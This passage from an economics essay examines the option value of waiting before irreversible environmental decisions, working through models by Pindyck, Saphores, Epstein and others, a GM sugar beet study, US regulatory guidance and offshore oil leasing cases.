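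In Pindyck's main model, the government can act on any date, and damage now rises with the square of the pollution stock. The model separates economic uncertainty, about how much harm a given stock does, from ecological uncertainty, about how large the stock will be. He found that both kinds raise the threshold for adopting the policy. When the social cost of pollution had a volatility of 20%, the benefits had to be more than twice the cost to justify adopting the policy at every stock level he considered. Ecological uncertainty had little effect once the stock was large, because random changes in the stock were then small in percentage terms.

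The exact figures are unreliable. In *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011) report that the formulas in two of Pindyck's papers, including the published version of this one, are incorrect, and they solve the problems numerically instead. But the result for economic uncertainty does not depend on those formulas alone. When the stock is very large, a few more years of emissions hardly change it, and the problem becomes almost the same as McDonald and Siegel's, whose threshold at 4% and 20% volatility is also twice the cost.

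The result for ecological uncertainty is less secure. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that Pindyck's random process allows the stock of pollution to fall below zero, which is physically impossible. With no uncertainty, the government in his example should act when the stock reaches 10.67 million tons. At the highest volatility he compared, Pindyck's method raised this threshold to 25.75 million tons, while ruling out negative stocks gave 18.50 million. Saphores also showed that with negative stocks ruled out, the threshold could never exceed 21.33 million tons, however high the volatility.

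Saphores then assumed that the variance of the fluctuations grows in proportion to the stock, and the conclusion reversed. When uncertainty is high enough, the government should act immediately, whatever the size of the stock. Damage rises with the square of the stock, so large upward swings do far more harm than equally large downward swings prevent. More uncertainty therefore raises the expected damage, while the policy costs the same. Low uncertainty can raise or lower the threshold.

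Pindyck had considered a related assumption, that the standard deviation of the fluctuations grows in proportion to the stock, and seen little evidence for it. He expected errors in forecasting the stock to come mainly from errors about emissions, which should not depend on how much pollution is already there. Saphores cited evidence that extreme weather had become more common as greenhouse gases increased. This does not directly support his assumption, which is about the amount of pollutant rather than the weather, but it is a good reason to study whether climate damage becomes more variable.

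### What carries over to public policy

The direction of these effects carries over to public policy better than their size. A government should require a larger margin when it expects to learn a lot about possible harm, and a smaller one when each year of delay would forgo large benefits. But it can't calculate the threshold precisely because it can't reliably measure V or the inputs to k.

A firm can often estimate V from the price of similar assets and infer from the market what return investors require for the risk. McDonald and Siegel note that a government cannot sell a claim on a canal's benefits to the public, so in their example V is only the analysts' best guess of the gain in social welfare. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, adds that many natural resources have no markets for their risks, so economists cannot price them with the kind of model they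 use for shares. The government has to choose a discount rate itself, and that choice can change the effect of uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel show that if investors are risk-averse and a project's value moves closely with the wider market, higher volatility can make the option to wait less valuable, because investors then require a higher return.

The rule also assumes that the government can tell when V crosses the threshold. Pablo Garcia, who later extended Pindyck's model, points out that the decision-maker in that model observes environmental quality perfectly at every moment. Real estimates contain errors, so an estimate can cross the threshold when the true value has not.

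Volatility is harder still to measure. Pindyck chose 20% a year for the social cost of pollution because this implies a standard deviation of 200% over a century, which he thought matched the uncertainty about that cost. But volatility should include only the uncertainty that new information eventually resolves. If only half of the variance Pindyck assumed were ever resolved, at a steady rate, volatility would be 14% a year, and the threshold in McDonald and Siegel's formula would be 1.6 times the cost instead of 2.0.

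A constant σ also means that the same amount of news arrives every year. If research will settle most of the questions within ten years, the threshold should fall towards the cost over that time, but the formula keeps it at twice the cost forever. The threshold should also be lower if the chance to act might disappear. McDonald and Siegel show that a risk of V suddenly dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher interest rate. At a 4% interest rate and 20% volatility, a 4% chance of such a drop each year lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.6 times the cost.

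Finally, a geometric random walk never falls below zero, so a government that acts can never lose more than I. Policies can do harm well beyond what they cost. If V instead moved by a fixed number of points a year and could become negative, the premium would be

annual standard deviation of V ÷ √(2r),

assuming no expected growth. For a policy that costs 100, with r at 4% and a standard deviation of 20 points a year, this comes to 71. The geometric version with 20% volatility gives a premium of 100. The premium is smaller even though the possible losses are larger, because the yearly swings in V no longer grow as V rises.

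## When waiting is worth little or does harm

The models so far rest on four assumptions: waiting keeps every choice open, news arrives whether or not the government acts, nobody else can take the opportunity, and the news itself does no damage. When one of these assumptions fails, the premium can fall to zero or become a penalty on delay.

### When delay is irreversible too

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that trout may never return to a lake polluted by sewage, even if the nutrients fall back to their old level, because another fish may have taken their place. In their model, the irreversible step is failing to control the pollution. A government that builds a treatment plant can let the pollution resume if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but if it waits and loses the trout, it can't get them back.

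The model also shows how to calculate the effect of learning when both courses may close off choices. The penalty on acting now is

value of the news after waiting − value of the news after acting.

For the dam, the second term was zero, because a government that had built it could no longer use the news.

Suppose that controlling pollution in the second period costs 4 and prevents damage of either 10 or nothing, with equal odds, and that the government will know which by then. Control is worthwhile on average, so learning the damage saves the government 4 in half of all cases and is worth 2. But the information has this value only if the government still has a choice. It may not, either because it acted early and already paid for both periods, or because it waited and can no longer prevent the damage.

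| | Early control can stop, saving its later cost | Early control is a sunk cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage is still preventable after a delay | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Delay makes the damage permanent | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The dam belongs in the top right cell and the trout in the bottom left, where the prospect of learning is a reason to act now. In the bottom right cell, both courses are irreversible, so the government cannot use what it learns later and should compare average costs and benefits.

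Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility that Pindyck weighed against each other in his timing model. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, describe two earlier papers. Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that if a country invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low, it cannot get rid of the equipment at once. In his model, later controls must be at least as strict as today's, and under that constraint early precaution is no longer the best policy. Alistair and David Ulph found in 1997 that even in a textbook model of global warming, the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions today.

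Being unable to undo something matters only if somebody will want to undo it. A government that learns that warming is severe will want to cut its emissions, but Gollier and colleagues thought it unlikely to want to cut them below zero, by removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. If they are right, today's emissions do harm but don't rule out any policy that the government would later choose. The argument would fail if governments came to want large net removals and could not achieve them.

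### When the scale of action can vary

In the forest example, a government that expected to learn how much clearing was ideal cleared 40 hectares instead of 49. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general condition for when the prospect of better information has this effect.

The amount that the last hectare cleared today adds to later welfare depends on what the government later believes about the facts. If a graph of this amount against that belief is concave (bending downward), better information calls for less clearing today, and if it is convex (bending upward), for more. If the graph is neither, the effect of better information depends on the odds and on what the research might find.

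News spreads out the beliefs a government may later hold without changing their average. A government that now gives a claim a 50% chance may later give it 10% or 90%, with each equally likely. The value of the last hectare is a concave function of that chance, so its average at 10% and 90% is lower than its value at 50%, and the prospect of news lowers its expected value.

For the fortieth hectare, let p be the chance that the ideal is 78 hectares rather than 20. The hectare's expected value in the second period is $58,000 × p − $20,000. When this is positive, the government would clear the hectare then anyway, so having cleared it early adds nothing. When it is negative, the government bears a loss it could have avoided by waiting. Plotted against p, the value of having cleared early rises to zero and then stays flat, so the curve is concave. At p = 0.5 this value is zero, but research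 will move p to 0 or 1, where the value averages −$10,000. Discounted at 0.9, this is the $9,000 tax found earlier.

Epstein proves that the condition holds for a planner who can pave farmland but never restore it, as long as each period's benefits depend only on how much land is paved in that period. The condition can fail when today's choice also affects how well off people will be later.

In Epstein's example, a person spreads her wealth over three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Better information does not always make her save more in the first period, even though spending is irreversible. It makes savings more useful, but it also makes her better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when she becomes 1% richer.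 Better information makes her save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

An irreversible investment can even create flexibility. In another of Epstein's models, a firm orders machines now and hires workers after learning more about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning is a reason to order fewer machines. If workers are of little use without machines, the firm may order more, because it needs the machines to benefit from a high price.

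#### Which preferences call for caution

Gollier and colleagues apply Epstein's theorem to a substance that people enjoy using but that may prove toxic. The harm depends on total use, including most of first-period use. Scientists will learn more about the toxicity before the second period.

Better science has two opposing effects on how much of a substance people use in the first period. It lets them adjust their later use to what they learn, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their later exposure vary more, because they will use a lot after good news and little after bad news. A prudent person responds to a riskier future by setting more aside, which here means using less of the substance today.

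If v(c) is the value of consumption c, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is −v‴/v″. In the cases where Gollier and colleagues obtain a clear rule, better information calls for less use today only if

prudence ≥ 2 × risk aversion.

If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition then reduces to γ ≤ 1, the same threshold as for Epstein's saver.

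In their numerical example, each unit of the substance does damage of either 1.15 or 0.8, with equal odds, and research can move these odds to at most 70:30 in either direction. With γ = 0.5, research this informative cuts the best first-period use from 10 units to 4. If people also cannot remove the substance from the environment, the best use falls below 2. With γ = 1, research has no effect on first-period use unless it is informative enough that people might wish to remove some of the substance. With γ = 2, better research raises first-period use if removal is possible, and can raise or lower it if removal is impossible.

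Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so evidence about preferences does not settle whether the prospect of learning calls for more or less caution. They also suggest that learning had little effect in some well-known climate models because those models set γ to 1, where the two forces cancel. Irreversibility itself still favours caution in this model, but when γ is above 1, the other effects of learning work in the opposite direction and may be larger.

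Economists disagree about how often this matters. In a later chapter on precaution, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that the advice holds more widely than economists had recognised. The advice fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but it holds whenever flexibility makes information more valuable. Both conclusions can be true, because how often the advice holds depends on which preferences and policies one considers typical.

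When land can be restored, the prospect of learning more can justify clearing more of it at first. In a version of the forest example, the government can restore land for $5,000 a hectare, and clearing up to 70 hectares is worthwhile in the first period. If it expects no news, it clears 65.5 hectares and plans to restore some of them. If it will learn whether the ideal for the second period is 78 or 20, it clears 67.75, because there is an even chance that it won't need to restore anything. Mäler also finds that learning can either raise or lower initial use when restoration has a fixed cost per unit. He associates the increase with small initial use, but in this example the increase requires large initial use.

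### When the government can learn only by acting

So far, a government that waited learned as much as one that acted. Now suppose the only way to find out whether the project that pays 4 or nothing works is to try it. As before, it costs 1, the odds are even and β is 0.9, so adopting it in full today is worth 1 and waiting without news is worth 0.9.

Trying a tenth of the project is better than either. The pilot costs 0.1 and returns 0.2 on average, for a gain of 0.1. If it shows whether the project works, the government carries out the other nine tenths only if it does, which gives a 50% chance of gaining 2.7 one period later. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.215 today, so the whole plan is worth 1.315. Waiting for free and certain news would be worth 1.35, only slightly more. If the news is free but uncertain to come, waiting is better than the pilot only when the chance of getting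 it is above 92%.

*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) traces this point to two 1984 papers, one by Miller and Lad and one by Freeman. Both showed that if people can learn the effects of using up a natural resource only by using some of it, they should develop at least a small part now. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. On that assumption, the best pilot is as small as possible, and its value approaches 1.35.

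Attanasi and Montesano assume instead that a larger trial is more likely to give an answer, just as felling more of a forest reveals more about its species. They define "testing value" as the gain from being able to learn through development, in addition to any news that arrives with time. If the one-tenth pilot is certain to reveal the truth and no other news will arrive, testing value is 0.315, the pilot's advantage over immediate adoption.

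The size of the pilot matters much more if it may teach nothing. Suppose that a trial covering a share f of the project has a probability f of revealing the truth, and that the government goes ahead with the rest if it learns nothing. The plan is then worth

f + (1 − f) × (0.9 + 0.45f).

A one-tenth pilot is now worth about 0.95, which is less than adopting the whole project at once. The best trial covers 61% of the project and is worth only 1.07. A one-tenth pilot beats full adoption only if it has at least a 22% chance of revealing the truth.

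Being able to test a resource by developing part of it can lead to more preservation or less. In Attanasi and Montesano's model, a government that would otherwise have preserved all the land may develop some of it to learn more, while one that would otherwise have developed everything may hold some back because the trial might show that it is worth saving.

The premium for waiting is weak when people can learn about a policy only by adopting it. The economist Joshua Gans has applied this argument to the adoption of AI. A pilot helps only if its results apply to the full policy and it does not itself set off the irreversible change. Testing a drug on a few hundred patients usually meets both conditions, while releasing a few animals of an invasive species meets neither.

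### When a rival can act first

The option to wait is worth less if someone else can take the opportunity in the meantime. If β is still 0.9 and free news will arrive, a 26% chance that a rival will take the 4-or-nothing project first makes waiting worse than acting now.

Rivals also respond to each other, which is the subject of real-options games. Suppose two companies can apply for the only licence to carry out the project. If they apply at the same time, a coin toss decides who gets it. If both wait, both will learn whether the project is good and, if it is, apply next period. The table gives one company's expected gain.

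| | Rival applies now | Rival waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply now | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.675 |

Each company does better by applying now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore apply at once and expect 0.5 each, although each would expect 0.675 if both waited.

The same pressure operates when a project's value drifts over time. In McDonald and Siegel's model, with r and δ at 4% and volatility at 20%, a company without rivals should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If two identical companies can invest in the same project and only the first earns anything, each has a reason to move just before the other as long as moving first is profitable. The threshold therefore falls to the cost, and the premium disappears. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that when the second company to adopt a technology also earns something, companies can keep trying to pre-empt each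 other until being first is worth no more than being second.

A government that cares about both companies loses nothing when one beats the other, but their haste reduces the total value from 1.35 to 1. It could recover the difference by awarding the licence in advance, so that the winner can safely wait. Pre-emption is a reason for a government to hurry only if the rival's success would leave the government's own people worse off, for example by giving a hostile state control of a trade route.

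Rivals can also make waiting more attractive. If every country can learn from another's experience whether a policy works, and adopting first brings no advantage, each would prefer to let another go first, and all of them may wait too long. The first country to adopt the 4-or-nothing project in full would gain 1, while one that learned from it would gain 1.35.

### When the news itself can cause a collapse

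In the two-period model, news cannot do harm on average, because a government can ignore it. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that it can do harm on average in systems that can collapse permanently, such as a bank that may fail or a colony that may revolt. When people's confidence in such a system falls below some level, they act in ways that may destroy it. Precise information spreads beliefs out, so it can push them below that level. Kirk concludes that better information makes collapse more likely, and that people will choose to know less to survive. He attributes this to irreversibility itself rather than to a failure of coordination.

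The mechanism is possible, but Kirk overstates how general it is. Suppose depositors leave a bank when they think the chance that it is sound is below 50%. The bank is sure to survive if they stay, but has only a 20% chance if they leave. If they start out 60% confident, they stay unless they learn something new. A perfectly accurate audit would have a 60% chance of reassuring them and a 40% chance of driving them away, which lowers the bank's chance of survival from 100% to 68%. But if they start out only 40% confident, the audit raises that chance from 20% to 52%. Information therefore harms survival only when depositors start out confident enough to stay, whereas Kirk's lemma says that the survival curve is concave around the threshold, which would make information harmful on both sides of it.

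Kirk's worked example has more serious problems. Two investors receive private signals about whether a system is sound, and it fails if either withdraws. Withdrawing pays nothing and continuing never pays less, so even the worst signal gives neither investor a reason to withdraw. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to continue forever, however precise the signals are. Kirk nevertheless assumes that they withdraw after a bad enough signal, and calculates that the probability that a sound system fails goes to 1 as the signals become perfectly precise. On his own assumptions it goes to 0, because investors in a sound system almost never receive such a signal.

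His other example is a colonial power that decides how heavily to tax a colony and how closely to monitor its stability. Nobody else makes a decision, so the example conflicts with the statistician David Blackwell's standard result that a single decision-maker who reasons correctly can never expect to lose by having better information. The ruler might use better information to take more profitable risks and so make a revolt more likely, but the ruler would still prefer to have the information.

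The audit is dangerous because depositors react to it. A regulator can ignore the audit but cannot make depositors ignore it, and if depositors start out confident, QOV can be negative. Waiting to learn can therefore do harm when the findings will be public and other people can set off the irreversible event.

### Whether every choice is irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Neil Manson have both questioned what "irreversible" means in arguments for precaution. Time runs in one direction, so in a literal sense nobody can undo anything. A government that delays a dam for ten years permanently loses a decade of electricity, and if it delays a vaccine, people die who would have lived. If "irreversible" means that something is lost forever, it applies to every option, including delay, and gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

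Limiting the term "irreversible" to serious losses does not obviously help. A policy's costs should already reflect how serious a loss is, so an extra penalty would count it twice. Whether a loss is permanent also depends on how one describes it. To a timber company, a replanted forest replaces the old one, but to a biologist who studied the old forest's beetles, it may not. Whoever chooses the description decides which side has to overcome the penalty.

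The first part of this objection has a good answer in the theory. The value of an action depends on which choices will still be available afterward, what they will cost, and whether news might make somebody want them, so there is no need to sort actions into reversible and irreversible ones. The calculation for the valley already includes the lost decade of electricity as a loss from waiting. But the government can still build the dam after waiting, whereas building it rules out the wild valley. If delay also removes a valuable choice, as it did for the trout, the value of news after waiting falls, and so does the penalty.

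The same approach avoids double counting. The NPV includes the permanent loss of the valley once, at its average value, and QOV includes only the gain from learning. If a policy is certain to cause a terrible loss, that loss can make the policy's NPV very negative without adding anything to QOV.

The problem of description is harder to dismiss, because whether a restored forest is as good as the original depends on what people value, which economics alone cannot settle. But calculating the NPV requires the same judgement, so the premium adds no new difficulty if the analyst uses the same measure of welfare for both. The objection does succeed against a simpler rule, in which officials apply a fixed penalty to policies they label "irreversible". Such a rule encourages people to attach the label to policies they dislike, and it ignores what is lost by waiting.

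### When a positive premium is justified

For a policy that the government must adopt in full or not at all, the case for a positive premium based on learning is secure when all of these conditions hold:

- Adopting the policy now would remove a later choice, or make it expensive, while waiting would keep that choice open.
- The government will still be able to adopt the policy later, and late adoption will still be worthwhile in at least some cases.
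- Useful news will arrive without the policy, before the government has to decide again.
- Some of the possible news would lead the government to adopt the policy, and some would lead it not to.
- The news will not cause other people to do irreversible damage.

The premium must still account for the losses from delay. Waiting is worth less when there is a rival or when damage is accumulating, and a cheap pilot may be better than waiting or full adoption.

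If the government can also choose the scale of the policy, these conditions guarantee that it should start smaller when it can never scale the policy back and each period's benefits depend only on the policy's scale in that period, as in Epstein's farmland model. They don't guarantee this if the government can scale the policy back at a cost, as in the forest repair example, or if today's choice also changes how well off people will be later. In those cases, the analyst has to check Epstein's condition for the policy in question.

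## How the premium has been measured and used in public decisions

Economists have theorized about QOV far more than they have estimated it. The OECD found only a handful of environmental studies that put a number on it. One likely reason is that, as Freeman and his co-authors pointed out, a planner who has already compared waiting with the other plans does not need the figure.

Applied studies therefore tend to calculate more convenient quantities, such as how valuable a policy must be before a government adopts it or how much permanent damage its benefits could justify.

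### Forests

In 1997 the economist Jon Conrad applied the random-walk model to old-growth forest. He assumed that the amenity value of the standing trees changes randomly over time and calculated how low it would have to fall to justify felling them. Because felling is irreversible, the premium is the amount by which the timber's value must exceed the trees' current amenity value.

In 2002, Erwin Bulte and colleagues estimated QOV for tropical forest in Costa Rica that farmers might clear. According to the OECD, they found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it. But two ordinary valuation questions mattered considerably more: how much weight to give the forest's benefits to the rest of the world, and how fast its value would rise as forests became scarcer. Heidi Albers and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study. The OECD knew of too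 little other evidence to say whether the result is general.

The second question can matter a great deal. At a discount rate of 4%, a forest that provides benefits of $1 million a year forever is worth $25 million. If those benefits grow by 2% a year, it is worth $50 million. Two analysts who disagree about the growth rate can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of two before either considers what the government might learn.

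### Asking people what waiting is worth

Fisher and Hanemann suggested that an interviewer could also measure QOV by asking how much the planner would pay for information about the future benefits of developing and preserving a site, given that the site stays undeveloped until the information arrives. They warned that the answer might depend on the wording, because the most a planner would pay for information can differ from the least the planner would accept to go without it.

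Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling pointed out that someone who agrees to pay for an environmental improvement today gives up the chance to learn first whether it is worth the money. They called this loss a "commitment cost" and predicted that people would offer less when they could wait and learn more. With Jay Corrigan, they tested the idea in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the alternative to paying now was to put off the decision for a year and learn more. The OECD reports that the commitment cost came to more than 75% of what respondents were willing to pay on average, though only 158 people took part.

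Elisabetta Strazzera and colleagues surveyed city residents in Sardinia about plans to improve a nearby wetland. Respondents who heard that researchers might learn more about the wetland's scientific and cultural value were willing to pay more for plans that avoided irreversible steps in the meantime.

These surveys suggest that ordinary people value waiting, but the Iowa figure is hard to interpret. Respondents who doubted that the clean-up would work, or who disliked being hurried, might have given the same answers as those who expected to learn something useful.

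The surveys also create a risk of double counting, because cost-benefit analysts often use the answers to measure a policy's benefits. If respondents have already reduced their offers because they would rather wait, an analyst who then adds an irreversibility premium deducts the value of waiting twice.

### Sugar beet and the one-euro question

The fullest application of the premium to a new technology concerns sugar beet genetically modified to survive certain herbicides. Farmers could control most weeds in the modified crop with a single herbicide instead of mixing several. But the beet's genes might spread through pollen to wild relatives, whose offspring could invade farmland, and nobody could then reverse the spread. In 1998 the EU in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops.

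Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, asked whether this moratorium was right for sugar beet. Nobody knew how much irreversible harm the crop would do, so they turned McDonald and Siegel's threshold around. Instead of asking how large the benefits must be to justify a given harm, they asked how much harm the expected benefits could justify. Wesseler's later work calls this amount the "maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible costs". The formula is

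tolerable irreversible cost = irreversible benefits + (reversible benefits ÷ hurdle rate).

In McDonald and Siegel's model, benefits must reach k/(k − 1) times the cost, a multiple called the hurdle rate. Reversible benefits are those that stop when farmers stop planting the crop.

Demont and colleagues estimated the reversible benefits with a model of the sugar market. They assumed that European farmers would eventually plant the new beet on 75% of their sugar beet land, adopting it half as fast as American farmers had adopted herbicide-tolerant soybeans. The benefits came to €199 a year per hectare of the new crop, all of which went to farmers. Consumers gained nothing because EU policy fixed the price of sugar. The estimate excluded seed companies' profits.

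The irreversible benefits were much smaller, at €1.59 per hectare. Farmers would use less pesticide and drive tractors over the fields less often, which would reduce lasting damage to health, wildlife and the climate.

To estimate the hurdle rate, Demont and colleagues measured how profit margins in sugar beet farming had grown and fluctuated between 1973 and 1995. Their preferred rate for the EU was 1.67, so the tolerable irreversible cost was 1.59 + 199/1.67, or about €121 per hectare a year. Over the whole area, this was €103 million a year, or €0.69 per household.

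They also reported a second version with a hurdle rate of 1.04. The table adds the result without a premium, where the hurdle rate is 1 and benefits need only match costs.

| Hurdle rate | Basis | Tolerable cost per hectare | Tolerable cost per household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No premium | €201 | €1.15 |
| 1.04 | Margins for the EU as a whole | €192 | €1.10 |
| 1.67 | Average of national hurdle rates | €121 | €0.69 |

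The premium changes the result of the cost-benefit test only if the irreversible harm costs the average household between €0.69 and €1.15 a year. Below that range the crop passes with or without the premium, and above it the crop fails even without the premium.

Most of this modest effect depends on how one averages across countries. When one country has a bad year for sugar beet, another may have a good one, so margins for the EU as a whole fluctuate much less than national ones. Demont and colleagues preferred the average of the national rates because the EU decides by weighted votes of its members. But if a single decision covers the whole EU and aims to maximise total welfare, the correct input under the theory is the volatility of the EU-wide margin, which gives 1.04 and almost no premium.

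National results varied widely, with a hurdle rate of 1.25 in France and 3.69 in Finland. Finnish farmers stood to gain more per hectare, €251 a year against €179 in France, but the tolerable cost was only €69 in Finland, against €145 in France. The tolerable cost was lower in Finland because margins there had followed a less favourable path, which has little to do with the ecological risks of the new beet.

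#### The missing information about harm

The premium in Demont and colleagues' study comes entirely from uncertainty about farmers' profits. They treated the irreversible harm as known, although they called it highly uncertain, and solved for the largest harm that would be acceptable. Their hurdle rate therefore doesn't account for what biologists might discover about the spread of genes, which was the most important thing to learn by waiting.

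Leaving this out can reverse the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the crop would do permanent harm worth €6 a year to each household, and a 90% chance that it would do no harm. The expected harm is €0.60 a year, so the crop passes even the strict version of the test. Approving it now brings an expected net gain of €1.15 − €0.60, or €0.55 a year. If research could first establish whether the crop was harmful, the EU would approve it only if it was harmless, and the expected gain from then on would be 90% of €1.15, or about €1.04 a year. At a discount rate of 4.5%, it would be worth waiting up to fourteen years for that research.

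The study has other weaknesses that work in the opposite direction. Past swings in profit margins partly reflect changes in weather and prices that would affect conventional beet too, so they are only a rough guide to how much anyone would learn about the new crop's advantages. Demont and colleagues also acknowledged that their choice of a random walk lowers the tolerable cost. If margins tend to return to a normal level after a good or bad year, a given fluctuation gives less reason to wait.

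Whether the moratorium was right therefore depends on how much households mind the possible harm, which the study did not measure. The working paper suggested that many would value avoiding it at more than a euro, citing evidence that consumers would pay to avoid genetically modified food, but people may avoid such food for reasons unrelated to wild plants. The published version, *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* (2004), kept the one-euro threshold and put the benefits lost to the moratorium at about €169 million a year. A later chapter, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), gave the same range of tolerable costs per hectare, from €50 to €212, but expressed doubt that the environmental harm would exceed it. The working paper and the chapter thus drew opposite tentative conclusions from the same figures, because calculating the premium did not supply the missing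 estimate of harm.

### Official guidance

For decades, government manuals have allowed for the value of waiting. In the United States, the main one is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003 to guide agencies in analysing new regulations. Under the circular, an agency that lacks good data should consider delaying its decision as one of the alternatives. If time will reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, the agency can assign a value to delay and count it as a cost of acting at once. It must also weigh the harm that delay may do to health, safety and the environment. The budget office replaced the circular with a revised version in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text.

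Circular A-4 covers regulations, so the irreversible cost is often the money that companies spend to comply. As in Pindyck's model of pollution policy, the premium then favours delaying an environmental rule.

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising policies and projects, also recognises that flexibility has value when officials expect to learn more. Neither manual sets a standard premium. This is sensible, because a fixed premium would not vary with how much officials will learn or what delay will cost, but it also makes it easy for an agency to mention option value without calculating it.

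### Offshore oil and the courts

American courts have considered how far an agency must go to account for the premium. The Department of the Interior leases areas of the seabed to oil companies under a schedule of sales that it draws up every five years. By law, the schedule must meet national energy needs while balancing the discovery of oil and gas against damage to the environment and the coast.

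The legal scholar Michael Livermore argued that the department was treating these sales as a now-or-never choice. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013), he concluded that ignoring the option to wait leads to drilling too early and to environmental damage that society would be better off avoiding. He expected this option to be worth most when the price of oil, the cost of extraction or the social cost of drilling was very uncertain.

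The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, challenged the 2012 to 2017 schedule in court, partly because the department had not put a figure on the value of waiting. In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the challenge. But the judges agreed that delay has "a tangible present economic benefit", because drilling may become safer and cheaper, and people will better understand the damage from fossil fuels.

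Quasi-option value covers only what the government does not yet know, such as whether a new method of containing spills will work. It excludes safety improvements in drilling that everyone already expects, because ordinary forecasts can include them.

The D.C. Circuit held that the department could consider the value of waiting without quantifying it. The department had considered delaying sales until it knew more about drilling safety and oil spill response, and it had scheduled sales in two Arctic seas late in the programme to allow time for research. Calculating the value would have required forecasting progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and estimating harms that nobody yet understood. The group admitted that the industry had no established practice of quantifying the value of information about environmental effects, and it did not propose a method.

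The court kept its ruling narrow. The judges suggested that refusing to use a method others had already established might have been irrational. Livermore, who argued the case for the group, wrote in *Offshore drilling*, an article for The Conversation, that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though it let the schedule stand. But the decision gives agencies little reason to develop a method, since they don't have to calculate the value of waiting if nobody else has shown how.

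The same case bears on when a decision becomes irreversible. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the group's challenge to the department's environmental review as premature because the government had not yet issued any leases, and until it does, it has made no "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". In the terms of the two-period model, adopting a schedule leaves the option to wait almost intact, whereas selling a lease transfers much of that option to an oil company. The company has good reason to wait for a higher oil price before it drills, but much less reason to wait for information about harm to other people.

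#### Later leasing programmes

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which prepares the Interior Department's schedules of offshore oil and gas lease sales, starts with a long list of areas and can remove some at each stage. BOEM's *2024–2029 National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Proposed Final Program* (2023) describes how a draft with 47 sales in 2018 became a proposal for up to 11 in 2022 and a final plan for three, all in the Gulf of Mexico. The government could still delay or cancel each sale if new information arrived. Production may not begin until a decade or more after the government issues a lease and can then continue for decades, so news about future oil demand matters a great deal.

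In November 2025 the Department of the Interior ordered a replacement offshore leasing program, with a target date of October 2026 (*Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program*, 2025). The first draft contained 34 sales, with 21 off Alaska, seven in the Gulf and six in the Pacific (BOEM, *11th National OCS Oil and Gas Leasing Program*).

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) estimates part of the value of waiting. For each area, it calculates a "hurdle price" for oil and gas. If the expected market price is above the hurdle, leasing now for prompt exploration is worth more than waiting five years. In its 2025 draft leasing program, the expected price exceeded the hurdle in every proposed area with potential for development. BOEM concluded that, from the perspective of option value, holding the sales was better than not holding them.

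This test does compare acting now with acting later, as Livermore wanted. But its result depends on a forecast of oil prices, and it covers only one length of delay, so an area that passes might still be worth more after a wait of ten or twenty years. The test also doesn't bind the Secretary of the Interior, who may include an area that fails it if other factors favour leasing.

BOEM's second argument from option value was that, because prices are volatile, keeping an area in the first draft lets the government study it further before deciding. This is correct at the draft stage, since officials can easily strike an area from a draft but may find it hard to add one back later in a process designed to narrow the list. The argument no longer applies once the government is about to sell the leases, because the irreversible choice is then to sell.

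The number of planned sales rose from three to 34 in about two years, while the statute still required the same balancing. Politics and views about energy needs clearly influenced the number more than any estimate of what the government might learn. The courts are unlikely to change that. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit rejected another challenge to a leasing programme. It said that parts of the record raised eyebrows, but upheld the programme because the law requires reasoned decisions, not perfect analysis.

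### Whether people wait long enough

In a laboratory experiment published in 2009, Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson tested whether people can find the right threshold by themselves. The value of an investment moved at random, and each subject decided when to pay a fixed cost to take it. Waiting was risky because the opportunity could disappear at any moment. The researchers varied the drift, volatility and risk of disappearance so that the best premium was low for some subjects and medium or high for others.

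Subjects invested at close to the right value on average when the best premium was low, but too early when it was medium or high. They still waited for higher values when the theory called for it, and with practice they came close to the best threshold by the last 20 rounds. So people seem able to learn to wait without knowing the mathematics if they can repeat the choice many times and see the results soon afterwards, but a government deciding whether to dam a valley can do neither.

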